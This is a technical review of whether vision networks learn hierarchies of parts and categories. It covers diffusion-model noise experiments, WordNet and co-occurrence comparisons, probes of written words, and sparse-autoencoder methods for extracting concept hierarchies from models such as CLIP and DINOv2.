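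The same model can also start from a real photograph. The researcher adds noise up to some intermediate time and lets the model remove it. The result differs from the original because the model has to fill in whatever the noise destroyed. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, used this procedure to look for signs of hierarchy in photographs.

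### Why the class should change suddenly

They began with the random hierarchy model, for which they could compute the best possible denoiser exactly. The calculation, known as belief propagation, starts with the probability that each noisy symbol was originally an "arc", a "spoke" and so on. It uses the rules to turn these into probabilities for the hidden symbols one level up, continues to the class, and then passes information back down. Let *p* be the probability that the calculation assigns to the correct symbol at one level. A whole group of *s* symbols is then correct with probability $q = p^s$. On the way up, the probability of the correct symbol at the next level is approximately

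$$p' = \frac{q + c\,r}{q + r}$$

Here $r = f(1 - q)$ is the weight left for the other groups the rules allow, and $c = (m-1)/(mv-1)$ is the share of those groups that are synonyms of the correct one.

With *v* = 32, *m* = 8 and *s* = 2, the rules allow a quarter of all possible pairs (*f* = 0.25). If the noise leaves each correct symbol at the bottom with a probability of 0.35, applying the formula repeatedly gives 0.38 one level up, 0.41 two levels up, and 0.97 for the class after ten levels. If the starting probability is 0.25, it shrinks at every step and is about 0.03 after ten levels, no better than guessing among 32 classes. The threshold is near 0.29. A small increase in noise that pushes the starting probability below this threshold therefore changes the class from almost certain to unknown, and the change is sharper when there are more levels.

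The probabilities for low-level symbols change gradually because each depends mainly on the noise at its own position and on a few neighbours. Even after the class is lost, some of the original low-level symbols remain and can become part of an input from another class.

The class changes sharply at an intermediate noise level only if *sf* is below about 1. The rules then forbid enough combinations to make it possible to detect and correct an error from neighbouring symbols. Above that value, errors spread, and in a deep tree even slight noise destroys the class. In the earlier case with *m* = 8, *v* = 16 and *s* = 2, *sf* is exactly 1, at the border. So even in the random hierarchy model, a hierarchy does not guarantee this sharp change.

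### What happened to photographs

Sclocchi and colleagues applied the procedure to 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, using a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without class labels. They then passed each original and its regenerated version through a ConvNeXt classifier and compared their features at every layer using cosine similarity.

At low noise, the early layers changed most and the class scores hardly at all. Around *t* = *T*/2, the similarity of the class scores dropped sharply, while that of the early layers kept falling gradually. Beyond this point, the early layers were the most similar. Three ResNet classifiers gave the same pattern. In two examples, a leopard became a butterfly with similar colours and black spots, and a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the headlights.

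These examples contradict a 2020 description of the procedure by Jonathan Ho and colleagues, who wrote that only large-scale features survive heavy noise. Sclocchi and colleagues argue that low-level details can survive after the class has changed.

The plots may exaggerate how sharp the drop is, because they show the peak of the distribution of similarities across photographs, not the mean. If some photographs keep their class and others lose it, the distribution can have two humps, and its peak can jump from one to the other even while the share of photographs that lose their class rises gradually.

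Using ConvNeXt's layers to represent levels of a hierarchy also assumes part of the conclusion. The network's design makes early layers respond to small regions, and training makes late layers respond to the class, whatever the structure of the images. The researchers describe the layers as a proxy and suggest extracting parts with image segmentation methods instead.

### Blocks that change together

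*Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024), a follow-up by the same three researchers and Noam Levi, looks for a more specific sign of a hierarchy. When a hidden symbol changes in the random hierarchy model, everything below it tends to change too. The paper therefore predicts that changes will come in blocks, which will be largest near the noise level at which the class changes.

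*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports a test on 344 photographs. Each photograph was the starting point for 128 runs of adding and removing noise, and the changes were measured with CLIP features. Between about 0.6*T* and 0.7*T*, where the class changes, the correlation between changes at different places fell off slowly with distance, following a power law. The susceptibility, which adds up these correlations and so grows with the size of the blocks, peaked at the same point.

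The correlated changes are better evidence than the change of class alone, because they show how changes spread across an image and don't depend on equating a classifier's layers with levels of a hierarchy. But 344 photographs are a small sample, and the correlations don't show whether a block is a wheel, a whole bicycle or a patch of wall.

### Compositional generalization during training

The hierarchy should also affect what a diffusion model can do at different stages of training. Alessandro Favero and colleagues extended the theory to this question in 2025. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, this and related work found that networks learn short-range correlations first and longer-range ones later, which correspond to higher levels of the hierarchy. Favero and colleagues also derived the lower data requirement for convolutional networks shown in the table above.

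If photographs follow the same pattern, a partly trained model should produce convincing wheels before convincing bicycles. It could then combine small parts in ways absent from its training images, but would often get their overall arrangement wrong. However, a model might also learn small patterns first because they recur more often, so the order of learning is weak evidence of a tree.

### From the grammar to photographs

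Three features of the random hierarchy model make the mathematics possible but fit photographs poorly:

- **A fixed tree.** Every input has the same number of symbols in the same groups. In photographs, a bicycle can fill the frame or occupy one corner, and a rider may hide half of it.
- **No ambiguity.** Each group of symbols has only one possible parent. In photographs, as the early work on visual words found, the same curved line can belong to a wheel or a plate.
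- **Random rules.** Synonyms in the model have nothing in common except their statistics. Two views of a wheel usually look alike, so a network can group them by appearance and may need far fewer examples than the theory suggests. The model also makes all synonyms equally common, which is unlikely in photographs.

There is some direct evidence against a simple tree. Sclocchi and colleagues mention work that splits images into wavelets, which are patterns of brightness at different scales, and finds connections that do not form a tree. They suggest that the choice of wavelets as the hidden variables may explain this.

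Cagnetta and colleagues make one numerical comparison with real images. With *L* = 3 and *m* between 5 and 15, their formula predicts that a network needs between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples to learn CIFAR-10, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This agreement is weak evidence, because nobody has measured *m* or *L* for photographs and the predicted range spans a factor of nearly 30.

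Success on the artificial data also doesn't show that networks tend to learn hierarchical explanations when simpler ones would work. In the random hierarchy model, a network can hardly succeed without recovering the hidden symbols. Photographs can be classified in easier ways, as BagNet's accuracy on ImageNet shows. The 2025 paper by Cagnetta and colleagues cites experiments on language in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical grammar and a simpler explanation. Neither transformers nor recurrent networks, an older design, consistently learned the hierarchical one.

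### Other data that would give the same transition

Data without hierarchy can produce a sudden change of class. Sclocchi and colleagues tested this with two round clusters of points in 1,024 dimensions. When they added noise and then removed it, the points began to switch clusters at around 0.6*T*. But all layers of a trained classifier changed together, and the curves for early and late layers did not cross. They conclude that the crossing is unique to compositional data.

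That conclusion is stronger than the control supports. The two clusters differ only in their average position, so the classifier has little to represent except which cluster a point belongs to. The data have no shared details that could stay the same when the cluster changes.

A slightly richer example would probably produce a crossing without a hierarchy. Suppose each image has a bright or dark background of 1,000 pixels and, independently, a small bright or dark mark of 10 pixels that determines its class. Every pixel also has fine random texture. Averaging over *n* pixels reduces noise by a factor of √*n*, so the background can tolerate about ten times as much noise as the mark before it becomes unreadable. As the noise increased, the texture would change first, then the class, and then the background. Early layers that record brightness would remain similar after the late layers had changed,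 even though the background is not a part of anything.

Real photographs contain broad patches of colour that behave like this background. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* notes that noise destroys fine detail in images before it destroys coarse variations in brightness. This effect may partly explain why the butterfly has the leopard's colours, though its black spots are harder to explain that way.

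The correlated blocks are harder to reproduce without a hierarchy, but not impossible. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* notes that earlier studies of non-hierarchical data found no growth in susceptibility or in the distance over which changes are correlated. In the two-cluster data, we would expect a switch to shift every position at once. That could raise the susceptibility, but the correlation would be the same at all distances instead of falling off as a power law. A magnet near its critical temperature, however, has both power-law correlations and a peak in susceptibility, even though its atoms form a plain grid with no tree of parts.

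A stronger test would compare photographs with artificial images that have the same colours and balance of coarse and fine detail, and recognisable classes, but no parts within parts. If the curves still crossed and the blocks still grew with the artificial images, the results would reflect those simpler properties. Researchers could also use photographs in which people have outlined the parts, such as those in SPIN, and check whether the blocks that change together follow the outlines of wheels and wings.

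## Object co-occurrence and WordNet as tests of learned taxonomy

The random hierarchy model concerns a hierarchy of parts, but a network might learn a taxonomy such as WordNet from different evidence. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) explains how word vectors can come to reflect WordNet's hierarchy without being trained on it. The theory assumes that words close together in WordNet co-occur in text more often than distant ones.

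### From word counts to a tree

The theory begins with a table that has one entry for each pair of words:

$$M_{ij} = 2\,\frac{R_{ij} - 1}{R_{ij} + 1}$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is how often words *i* and *j* occur near each other, divided by how often they would by chance, and its logarithm is the PMI. For weakly associated pairs, the entry is close to the PMI. Suppose four words have the following invented values.

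| | bird | fish | flower | tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| fish | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| flower | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| tree | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

An eigenvector of this table is a list of four numbers, one per word, that keeps its proportions when we multiply it by the table. Its eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows or shrinks. For the list (1, 1, −1, −1), the row for "bird" gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.3. Each of the other rows also gives 1.3 times its word's original number, so the eigenvalue is 1.3.

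| Eigenvalue | bird | fish | flower | tree | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| 1.3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | Animals from plants |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Bird from fish |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Flower from tree |

Word2vec approximately builds its vectors from the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. With two numbers per word, it would separate animals from plants but put "bird" and "fish" at the same point, while four numbers would be enough to separate all the words. Nava and Wyart prove that broad divisions come before fine ones in any regular binary tree where association is positive and falls with distance.

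The researchers tested the prediction on WordNet trees of 15 unambiguous words. The predicted leading eigenvectors matched those of real word2vec vectors much better than when the words were shuffled. The same was true of the vectors that Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, uses to score possible next words. Word counts alone also roughly reproduced a perpendicular relation between broad and narrow concepts that Kiho Park and colleagues had reported in language models. A tree-like geometry is therefore weak evidence that a model has a special mechanism for handling kinds.

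### Objects that share a scene

Photographs meet Nava and Wyart's condition much less well. A fork often appears with a plate because people use them together, but a spaniel seldom appears with a wolf, though both are canines. Psychologists call the first relation thematic and the second taxonomic. *Semantic Relatedness and Taxonomic Word Embeddings* (2020) defines two things as thematically related when they occur together in events and play complementary roles there.

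General terms such as "animal" are also a difficulty. A sentence can mention both "bird" and "animal", but in a photograph of a bird, the bird and the animal are the same object. Seven of the 15 words in each of Nava and Wyart's trees are such general terms.

We can reuse the numbers from the four-word table for photographs of a cat, a sofa, a horse and a cart. Cats appear with sofas and horses with carts, so these pairs get 0.5 and all other pairs get 0.1. The second eigenvector separates the cat and sofa from the horse and cart, which divides indoor things from outdoor ones and puts the two animals on opposite sides. The eigenvectors reflect whatever grouping produced the counts, which need not be a taxonomy.

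In an early study, *Deriving Visual Semantics from Spatial Context*, Treder, Mayor-Torres and Teufel (2020) used ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have labelled every pixel. They counted which of 1,140 kinds of object appear in which kinds of scene, and computed vectors for both. They wanted soap and a towel, for example, to have similar vectors because both belong in bathrooms. They tested the scene vectors statistically and found that indoor, urban and natural scenes were each more similar to scenes in their own group than to those in the other two.

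That result is unsurprising because most indoor scenes contain walls and most outdoor ones contain sky. Several hundred scene categories also give more than 200,000 pairs to compare, so even a small difference would be statistically significant. The vectors came from human labels, so they describe regularities in the scenes, not what a network learned from pixels.

### Centred kernel alignment

To compare a network with such vectors, researchers need a measure that works when the two have different numbers of dimensions. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of similarities between objects. We subtract the average vector from every object's vector, then take the dot product of each pair of objects. This gives a table *K* for the network and a table *L* for the co-occurrence vectors. Linear CKA is

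$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

It is 1 if the two tables have the same proportions and 0 if they do not overlap at all.

Suppose a network represents each object with two numbers. The first is 1 for an animal and −1 for an artefact, and the second is 1 for indoors and −1 for outdoors. The cat is (1, 1), the horse (1, −1), the sofa (−1, 1) and the cart (−1, −1). The co-occurrence vectors record only the second number. The numerator of the CKA is 16 and the two square roots in the denominator are √32 and 4, so the CKA is 16/22.6, or 0.71. Comparing the network with a pure taxonomy, which records only the first number, also gives 0.71. A good match with co-occurrence therefore does not show that a network arranges objects by scene rather than by kind.

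Half of the 16 comes from the diagonal of the tables, where each object is paired with itself. Shuffling the object names doesn't change this half. With few objects and many dimensions, unrelated features can have a CKA well above zero, so we need a baseline to interpret a score.

### Learning from what the eye sees next

*Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues, 2026) used CKA to test whether a network can learn thematic relations from video. An earlier related study, *Learning Object Semantic Similarity with Self-Supervision* (2024), used a curated dataset in which the researchers set the transitions between objects by hand. The 2026 study used about 3,600 hours of everyday video from head-mounted cameras. A second network estimated where the wearer was looking, and the researchers cropped each frame around that point to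 imitate central vision, the sharp middle of the visual field.

They trained the networks with a version of MoCo v3, a contrastive method. It matched frames up to a few seconds apart, instead of two crops of one picture, so that the features would change slowly over time. If a cook glances from a fork to a plate, this training makes the features of the two objects more alike, even when no single crop contains both.

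For the comparison, the researchers counted how often labelled objects occur together in three image collections, COCO, ADE20K and Visual Genome, and trained GloVe vectors on the counts. They took the networks' features from separate pictures of isolated objects. In a map of the COCO vectors, the broadest division separates indoor things from outdoor things, and the cat is near the couch, much as in the invented example.

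The table gives CKA scores for COCO from a robustness check that used half of the object pictures at a time.

| Training | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frames, no slowness | 0.331 | 0.471 |
| Crops around the gaze, no slowness | 0.336 | 0.424 |
| Crops around the gaze, with slowness | 0.340 | 0.500 |
| Whole frames, with slowness | 0.351 | 0.507 |

Cropping without slowness lowers the transformer's score, probably because the crop cuts out neighbouring objects. Matching frames over time raises the score by 0.076, which more than offsets the drop. The differences for ResNet-50 are small. The study's significance tests cover 100 random starts of GloVe but not repeated trainings of the vision networks, so it is unclear how stable the small gaps would be.

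Most of the score may not come from learning. HMAX, an older model of the visual system that does not learn, scored only 0.08 lower than the trained ResNet-50, although its accuracy on a 100-class recognition test was 56.6 percentage points lower. The paper does not give scores for shuffled object names, which would show how much of the remaining match is an artefact of CKA.

One trained transformer's groupings only partly match object co-occurrence in the video. It places pizzas near refrigerators and trucks near motorcycles, but fails to group cups, forks and bananas. Trucks and motorcycles are also both vehicles, so their closeness could reflect shared category as easily as co-occurrence.

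### Distances in WordNet

Other studies compare networks with WordNet directly. In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2025) represented each class by the weights that link a network's last features to it. They computed the cosine similarity between every two classes and compared the results with WordNet's path similarity, which is usually 1 divided by one more than the number of steps between two entries. Two entries directly under the same parent are two steps apart, so they score 1/3.

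Filus and Żarski score the match by rescaling both tables to run from 0 to 1 and taking the cosine between them. This score is easy to misread because, unlike a correlation, it is high for two tables of positive numbers even when they are unrelated. If the entries were random and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the expected cosine would be about 0.75. Real similarities are not evenly spread, so the right baseline would have to come from shuffling the class names.

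Changes in the match during training are better evidence of learning than any single score. On Mini-ImageNet, the match rose rapidly early in the training of six supervised networks, and it rose faster in the convolutional networks than in the transformers. Part of the match therefore came from training, whatever the baseline.

*Semantic Depth Matters* (2025) measures the WordNet depth of the categories reflected in a network's class similarities, where deeper categories are more specific. The root, "entity", is level 1, and "vertebrate" is level 9. DINOv2 and CLIP reached levels of about 7.5 to 7.9, deeper than most of the supervised networks. The paper calls DINOv2's result surprising because the model was trained without labels or captions.

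The number of steps between two classes in WordNet may also be a poor measure of distance for images. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) measured how well networks recognise objects in composite images as the semantic distance between two classes grows. Accuracy fell steadily when the researchers measured distance with image classifiers. When they counted steps in WordNet, accuracy fell and then rose again in every model they tested, including CLIP. One likely reason is that WordNet's steps are uneven. Its editors drew many fine distinctions among animals, so two similar dogs can be as many steps apart as two very different tools.

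### Labels, likeness and meaning

A network's features can match WordNet because the network was trained on labels or captions, because objects in the same category look alike, or because the network learned something about meaning. Telling these explanations apart requires different comparisons.

Researchers can measure the effect of labels and captions by comparing networks trained with and without them, ideally on the same images. DINOv2, which was trained without labels or captions, reached about the same depth in WordNet as CLIP, which was trained with captions, so a network can reflect fairly specific kinds without either. This does not show that labels and captions have no effect, because DINOv2 and CLIP also differ in their training images.

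WordNet's animals largely follow biological descent, and related animals tend to look alike, so a program that sorted photographs by outline and colour would recover part of the tree. An untrained network gives an estimate of this plain visual likeness. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) uses such controls to study how adults extend a word from example pictures to new ones. It measures how far each new picture is from the examples in the feature spaces of eight trained encoders and an untrained ResNet-50, and in raw pixels. If people's answers followed the untrained network's distances as closely as the trained encoders', plain likeness would be enough to explain the answers.

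To separate meaning from appearance, researchers have to hold appearance constant or choose cases where it conflicts with category. A dolphin looks more like a shark than like a cow, but the dolphin and the cow are both mammals. If a network placed the dolphin nearer the cow, visual similarity would be a poor explanation. *Do Vision Models Encode Object-Level Semantic Relatedness?* uses a related design, testing 20 networks on taxonomic pairs, such as dog and wolf, and thematic pairs, such as dog and leash, alongside wrong answers that share the object's colour or shape.

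Transformers and networks trained with captions did better on this benchmark than convolutional and image-only networks with similar ImageNet accuracy, but DINOv2 and CLIP were close in the comparison of depth in WordNet. Captions may help mainly where appearance is misleading, and a comparison over all pairs of classes would hardly show that benefit.

### Written words as images

Pictures of written words are a cleaner test because a word's spelling reveals little about what kind of thing it names. "Porsche" and "Ferrari" look no more alike than "Porsche" and "porch". A researcher also knows what a written word means without interpreting a cluster.

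*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* tests 14 vision models with 1,481 words and names. A program printed each one on 96 photographs that contained no other detectable text. It also made a control version of every picture, with the letters scrambled into a textured patch of the same size, position and colour. Subtracting the control's features from the word's features removes most of the effect of the background and of the word's width. The word's vector is the average difference over the 96 photographs, minus the average for the whole vocabulary.

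The first two columns below show the percentage of a word's ten nearest neighbours that share its category, which is either one of six kinds of noun or one of six industries. The last two show the percentage of countries whose ten nearest neighbours include their capital, or of words whose ten nearest neighbours include their synonym.

| Model | Same kind of noun | Same industry | Capital | Synonym |
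|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-H | 27 | 35 | 60 | 6 |
| DINOv3-7B | 31 | 33 | 60 | 10 |
| DINOv2-G | 18 | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Web-DINO-1B | 19 | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| CLIP-B | 30 | 34 | 55 | 20 |
| Untrained transformer | 18 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B, given text | 71 | 74 | 97 | 74 |

The two largest DINOv3 models, DINOv3-H and DINOv3-7B, were trained on images alone. They match CLIP-B on everything except synonyms, while the older image-only models do no better than the untrained transformer. All the vision models are far behind Qwen3, a text encoder.

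Letter shapes can also be misleading. For one word in three, the untrained transformer's ten nearest neighbors included a word that differs by a single letter, such as "touch" for "torch". The researchers therefore sorted the words into four groups by spelling, with equal numbers from each category in every group, so that spelling group alone could not predict category.

The large DINOv3 models also connect written words with the objects they name. For more than half of 200 class names, DINOv3-H's vector for the written name was closer to the average vector for photographs of that class than to the average for any of the other 999 classes. The match was almost as strong when the researchers used only photographs without detectable text, so labels in the photographs can't explain it. DINOv3-7B did much worse on this test, even though DINOv3-H learned from that model, and the researchers don't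 know why.

### Word width and the size of the model

In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) trained probes at every layer of several vision transformers. Their main test trains a classifier on photographs and applies it to written class names, or the reverse. They compared three encoders of about a billion parameters trained on the same images. CLIP succeeded only in roughly the last tenth of its layers. The two image-only encoders, one trained with the DINO method and one by filling in masked patches, stayed near chance at every layer. The DINO encoder is Web-DINO-1B from the table above, so results from two different methods indicate that it encodes little of what words mean.

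Word width is a confound because longer words take up more space. To measure its effect, Karki and colleagues replaced words with blank rectangles of the same width and trained the same probes on them. They expressed each accuracy as a share of the possible improvement over chance. Suppose a probe sorts words into four length ranges with 85 per cent accuracy, where chance is 25 per cent. Its score is (85 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 0.8. If the probe trained on rectangles reaches 70 per cent, its score is 0.6, and only the difference of 0.2 counts as evidence that the encoder represents letters.

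They used the same control when testing whether a word is concrete or abstract, and also matched the two groups for length because abstract words tend to be longer. For class names, they paired each word with a lookalike, such as "horse" with "house". In its last layers, CLIP increasingly favoured the correct name for a photograph over the lookalike, but the two image-only encoders did not.

In the closest of these tests to taxonomy, a probe sorts written words into ten WordNet categories, such as animals, tools and trees. The image-only encoders of about a billion parameters had almost no semantic information in this and the concreteness test combined. A DINO model with 7 billion parameters did much better and also linked words with photographs, but it had trained on 8 billion images instead of 2 billion. Between 300 million and 2 billion parameters, where the training images were the same,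 extra size mainly improved the encoding of letters and word length, so size alone is unlikely to explain the larger model's better results.

Training images that contain text may be part of the explanation. DINOv3's images came mainly from public Instagram posts, and *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* suggests that words appearing together in a picture could supply the same co-occurrences as ordinary text. For example, a map shows "Germany" near "Berlin", and a menu lists many foods. An image-only model might then learn relations between written words as Nava and Wyart describe, even though the objects in photographs do not meet their condition. Karki and colleagues found modest gains from text-rich training images, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

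Neither study shows that the word vectors form a tree. Six kinds of noun or ten categories make up only one level of a taxonomy, and the link between a country and its capital is not taxonomic. One could apply Nava and Wyart's test to DINOv3-H's vectors for written words, with the same 15-word trees and shuffled-word baseline. If the leading eigenvectors separated plants from animals before separating birds from fish, that would be direct evidence that the vectors encode more than one level.

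## Part and category hierarchies extracted from a network's features

WordNet can only confirm relations that its editors listed. Other researchers instead extract recurring units from the network's features and look for relations between them, such as a wheel unit that belongs under a car unit. This avoids imposing an outside taxonomy, but the extraction method can impose its own hierarchy.

### A car detector built from wheels and windows

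The simplest example involves single neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that detects cars in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). The neuron is in mixed4c, the layer that supplied the vocabulary for the visual probing studies. Its incoming weights favour windows at the top of the region it covers and wheels at the bottom. It therefore depends on the arrangement of the parts as well as their presence, much like a rule in an image grammar.

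The relation comes from these weights, which are part of the network, rather than from a clustering program or a table of co-occurrences. Olah and colleagues call a group of connected neurons a circuit. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights, and researchers can test this.

The hierarchy is harder to follow one layer later. InceptionV1 has no separate car neuron there and spreads information about cars over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues believe this saves neurons and works as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. Another neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Because a single neuron doesn't reliably represent one part or category, later methods look for directions that combine many neurons. Olah and colleagues say they have only anecdotal evidence that other networks contain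 the same circuits.

### Links between layers

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) extends the search to whole networks, one ImageNet class at a time. The method clusters the network's features to divide photographs of the class into regions, starting at the last layer and subdividing each region at each earlier layer. It then passes each region through the network separately and uses k-means to group the regions at each layer into concepts.

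To link two concepts, the method calculates how moving the earlier layer's features slightly towards the earlier concept would change the later layer's features. The strength of the link is the share of the later concept's examples whose later-layer features would move closer to that concept's centre. In VGG16, for example, a "wheel on the road" concept for tow trucks had links from wheels and from asphalt in the layer below, so links can reflect an object's setting as well as its parts. In the last layer, classes had about two concepts on average, typically the object and its background.

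Kowal and colleagues tested the concepts by suppressing one at each of four layers. Across 50 classes, accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions, so the concepts matter to the classifier. The result is weaker evidence for a hierarchy, because the method finds small regions only by subdividing larger ones and would produce nested regions even from an untrained network.

### Sparse autoencoders

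K-means assigns each region to one cluster. A sparse autoencoder instead describes a feature as a sum of a few units from a long list. For a feature *x*, it computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *z* lists how active each unit is, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one unit's direction, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed feature. Training minimises

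$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises total activity, which keeps most units at zero, and *λ* sets the balance between the two.

This penalty can discourage general units. Suppose a spaniel has the feature (1, 1, 0) and a terrier (1, 0, 1), where the first number represents what dogs have in common. An autoencoder could describe the spaniel with a "dog" unit and a "spaniel" unit, each with an activity of 1, for a total of 2. It could also use a single unit that points in the direction (1, 1, 0), with an activity of √2 (about 1.41). Both reconstruct the feature perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training may produce a spaniel unit and a terrier unit but no dog unit. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka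 Sparse Autoencoders* and find that it grows with the number of units.

Some general units appear even so. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a plain sparse autoencoder with 12,288 units on each of DINOv2's 40 layers. They used the class token, an extra vector that summarises the whole image. For each unit, they found the lowest WordNet entry above all the ImageNet classes to which it responded, and calculated

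$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{classes to which the unit responds}}{\text{ImageNet classes under that entry}}$$

One unit in layer 24 responded to seven kinds of bird. The entry above them in the category hierarchy covers 59 classes, so the unit's coverage was 7/59, or 0.119. Ninety units in layer 36 responded to more than one class and had a coverage of 1. They included units for whales, sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, and warships.

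These units match the taxonomy closely but make up less than 1 per cent of the layer. The whale unit covers only orcas and grey whales, which look alike. Olson and colleagues do not report results for an untrained DINOv2, which would show how many such groups come from visual similarity alone. They write in their discussion that the early layers match the taxonomy better, which contradicts their results.

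In the early layers, the autoencoders reconstructed the class token very accurately with very few units, because the token contained almost no information about the image. An accurate and sparse reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the units are meaningful.

### Nested groups of units

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, encourages general units by design. It arranges its units in a fixed order and divides them into groups. The first group must reconstruct the feature alone, then the first two groups together, and so on. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) gives the reconstruction from the first *m* units as

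$$\hat{x}^{(m)} = D_{0:m}\, z_{0:m} + b$$

where *D* holds the units' directions. Training minimises the sum of the errors $\lVert x - \hat{x}^{(m)} \rVert_2^2$ over all the group boundaries *m*.

Suppose the first group has only one unit for the spaniel and the terrier, and ignore the constant *b*. A spaniel unit would reconstruct the spaniel perfectly but leave a squared error of 1.5 for the terrier, a mean of 0.75 across the two. A unit pointing towards their average, (1, 0.5, 0.5), leaves a squared error of 0.5 for each. Training therefore favours a general dog unit in the first group and leaves the differences between breeds to later groups. Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on language models and found that specific units absorbed fewer of the general ones.

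But the same arithmetic favours a shared first unit for any two features of equal length that overlap, whatever the reason for the overlap. A tyre and an umbrella could share a first unit because both are dark. The order from general to specific therefore comes partly from the training objective.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows how this can affect a comparison with a taxonomy. It applies a Matryoshka autoencoder to iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, with groups of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 units to match the collection's numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. In later groups, the species that activate a unit tend to be more closely related. The paper takes this as a sign that the two hierarchies can align. But the three units in the first group must reconstruct every photograph, so they will probably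 respond to a wide range of species even if the network has learned nothing about biological classification.

### From patch features to parents and children

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, used a Matryoshka autoencoder to extract named hierarchies from CLIP. They introduced the method as Insight in January 2026. It takes the features of 196 patches per image from CLIP's last layer. These features are noisy, so Insight averages them across similar patches, using a small added layer that learned from a DINO model which patches belong together. The autoencoder has 8,192 units in six groups, with about 65 units in the first group and over 4,400 in the last. It keeps only the strongest activations, an average of 12 per patch, instead of penalizing activity.

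The autoencoder orders the groups but does not link individual units. For that, Wittenmayer and colleagues check how often one unit is active in the same patches as another:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{p:\, i, j \text{ active}} A_{jp}}{\sum_{p:\, j \text{ active}} A_{jp}}$$

Here $A_{jp}$ is the activity of unit *j* in patch *p*. If $C_{ij}$ is at least 0.75, unit *i* becomes a parent of unit *j*. Using patches rather than whole images avoids some false links. For example, cows and fields often appear in the same photograph, but a unit that responds to fields need not be active on the cow itself.

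Unlike PMI, the formula does not correct for how common the parent is. A unit active in 80 per cent of all patches would become a parent of most other units by chance. Shuffling each unit's activity among the patches would show how many of the links arise this way.

Insight names a unit by finding the word or phrase whose vector from CLIP's text encoder is most similar to the unit's direction. This works poorly for later groups, whose units record only what the earlier ones left out. For example, a unit for alloy wheels may hold little information about cars because a "motor car" unit already supplies it. Insight therefore adds the parents' directions to the unit's own before searching for a name. Some names are still too general, including those of several units under "sun lounger".

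### Wheel and car, spaniel and dog

The rule for parents treats parts and kinds alike. The table shows invented activity totals for two pairs of units.

| Child and parent | Child's activity | Share where parent is active | Parent's activity | Share where child is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel and car | 100 | 0.90 | 800 | 0.10 |
| Spaniel and dog | 100 | 0.90 | 800 | 0.10 |

Insight would link wheel to car and spaniel to dog, although a wheel is part of a car and a spaniel is a kind of dog. In both pairs, the parent feature (car or dog) is nearly always active where the child feature (wheel or spaniel) is, while the child is seldom active where the parent is. These rates can be identical for the two pairs because a wheel covers a small part of most cars, while a spaniel covers most of a few dogs.

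Wittenmayer and colleagues intend their links to cover both category and part relations. The family of units under "motor car", for example, contains "military vehicle", which is a kind, and "alloy wheels", which is a part. Other families group units by material, such as lace, or by looser associations, such as "electricity" with "solar panel" and "charging". A unit can also have several parents, so the result is a network of associations rather than a tree.

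Comparing where units are active within a single image could help distinguish parts from subcategories. In a photograph of a spaniel, the spaniel unit should be active in most of the patches where the dog unit is active, while a wheel unit should be active in only a few of a car's patches. The test would fail for a spaniel unit that responds only to the ears, or for a close-up of a wheel.

### Benchmarks and human ratings

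Insight retains most of the information in CLIP's features. The table compares it with linear classifiers trained on CLIP for the first two tests and with CLIP-DINOiser, the source of the smoothing method, for the third.

| Test | Without the units | Insight |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 80.2 | 78.9 |
| Accuracy on Places365, a set of scenes (%) | 55.1 | 55.4 |
| Labelling image regions, average of eight tests (mIoU, %) | 41.4 | 41.3 |

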